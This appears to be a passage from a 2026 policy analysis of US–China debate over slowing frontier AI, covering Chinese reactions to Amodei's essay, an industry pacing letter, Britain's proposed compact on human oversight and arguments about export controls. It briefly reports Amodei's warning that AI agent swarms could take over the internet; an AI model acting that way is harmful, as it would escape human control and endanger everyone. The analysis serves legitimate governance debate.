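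Guo was answering an American proposal, Dario Amodei's essay of September 12. Amodei argued for a slower industry, but he also wanted Washington to stop China from buying advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. He called for action against smuggling and remote access to data centers too, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). To Beijing, this would look like a limit on everyone's research plus a tighter limit on China's chips. China's rejection of that package is weak evidence about how it would respond to an equal cap, or one that let it catch up. None of these official statements specifies a limit that China would accept.

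Some Chinese officials worry about AI itself. Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. For that ministry, security probably includes the Party's hold on power, so the call may support tighter control at home more than limits agreed with the United States. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen about human control also express a fear of losing control of AI, and he did not tie them to who was ahead.

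Other Chinese commentary, including in state media, said that Washington had sought AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, according to Asia Times (2026). The commentators expected more American controls, which they thought would push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. A government that believed this would see little need to accept a cap in exchange for relief from export controls. But state media have an obvious reason to project confidence, and Chinese officials still object to the controls, which suggests that the controls hurt.

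Chinese scholars outside government have been more positive about the talks than about any restriction. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make relations more durable. His comment supports steady diplomacy, which is far short of supporting inspectors in data centers.

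The American analyst Scott Singer doubts that Beijing's rejection is permanent. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), he attributes it to geopolitics and thinks it may change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The Chinese statements are compatible with this view, since they reject a slowdown proposed by Americans without denying that AI could be dangerous.

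### Requests from the industry and from Britain

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter had nearly 1,400 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies by mid-September, up from just over 1,000 in July. It calls for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning ways to slow down and prove it, but not for a cap. A government could support this without deciding whether to slow down, which makes it one of the easier requests to grant.

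The executives went further over the weekend of September 12, when Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called for slower frontier development. Amodei predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He also said pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China, although the chip restrictions in his essay made that cooperation harder to get. OpenAI's later proposal to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people also didn't include a numerical cap.

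Anton Leicht, Singer's co-author, described three steps that would have to come next. First, the companies would need a common standard for slower research, perhaps based on model capabilities or on the share of compute they use for development. They would then need a way to check compliance, such as Amodei's embedded evaluators. Finally, the government would have to make the standard law so that no company could ignore it, remove legal barriers to coordination and eventually extend the arrangement abroad. Leicht saw problems at each stage. Amodei had described his ideas, but the rest of the industry had barely responded in substance, and if one major developer refused to join, the risk could remain almost as high. Some people also argued that the president could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating.

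On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these four aims is a limit on compute or capability. Washington and Beijing could probably sign a mild version, because the aims are close to what Trump and Xi have already discussed. Independent checks would be the difficult part, and Trump had also stated his opposition to global regulation 11 days before Burnham's speech, which is another obstacle.

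### Talk now or widen the lead first?

American policy experts disagree about whether Washington should raise pacing with Beijing at all. Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, thinks the two countries cannot reach a useful agreement while China believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for breaking its promises. Before the May summit, he recommended narrow safety talks combined with much tighter export controls in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

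He cites the AI dialogue that the two governments held in 2024. By his account, Washington sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He also says that Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. The United States and the Soviet Union reached no substantive nuclear agreements until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had frightened both, and China has had no comparable experience. Nine months after the crisis, Washington and Moscow signed agreements on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Trump and Xi have agreed on something like the hotline, but not on a restriction like the test ban.

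McGuire estimates that closing the gaps in export controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. China would then fear American AI enough to value even modest limits on it, and would keep its side of a bargain for fear of getting caught. This argument supports an American cap only after the lead has grown.

McGuire's plan depends on Washington still wanting the deal at that point, and Trump already treats the existing lead as a reason not to slow down. McGuire also expects a frightened China to negotiate, but under the theory of deterrence by sabotage, a frightened rival may attack data centers instead. He claims that nobody could verify an agreement, whereas Harack and colleagues thought states could verify limits on data center computing after five years of serious work.

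Events since May fit McGuire's view fairly well, because China has accepted talks and a warning channel but no constraint on its development. They do not prove it, because Washington has shown no interest in constraining its own development either. McGuire also predicted that nuclear weapons would probably be the only military area where both countries would give up the advantages of AI. The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons, but by Bessent's description it requires only that a human take part, so neither country has to give up much.

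The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, wanted to begin immediately. Its *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published two weeks before Xi's state visit, urged the two governments to find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. It argued that this could make it easier to keep AI under human control despite the competition. Sharing research might interest Beijing more than another discussion of risks would. McGuire would object for the same reason, since he thinks China uses safety talks to gain access to the technology it needs to catch up.

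The two recommendations rely on different fears. McGuire expects China to accept limits once it is sufficiently afraid of American dominance. The case for exploring pacing now is stronger if both governments could come to fear losing control of AI, as Singer thinks Beijing may. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests that the governments start by exchanging technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. The leader would give up little, and the exchange would show whether Chinese officials now want to discuss the technology or still mainly want to discuss chips.

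Washington has recently followed McGuire's advice more closely, with safety talks and new chip restrictions in the same week, although it still licenses sales of the H200. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they have to settle tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce.
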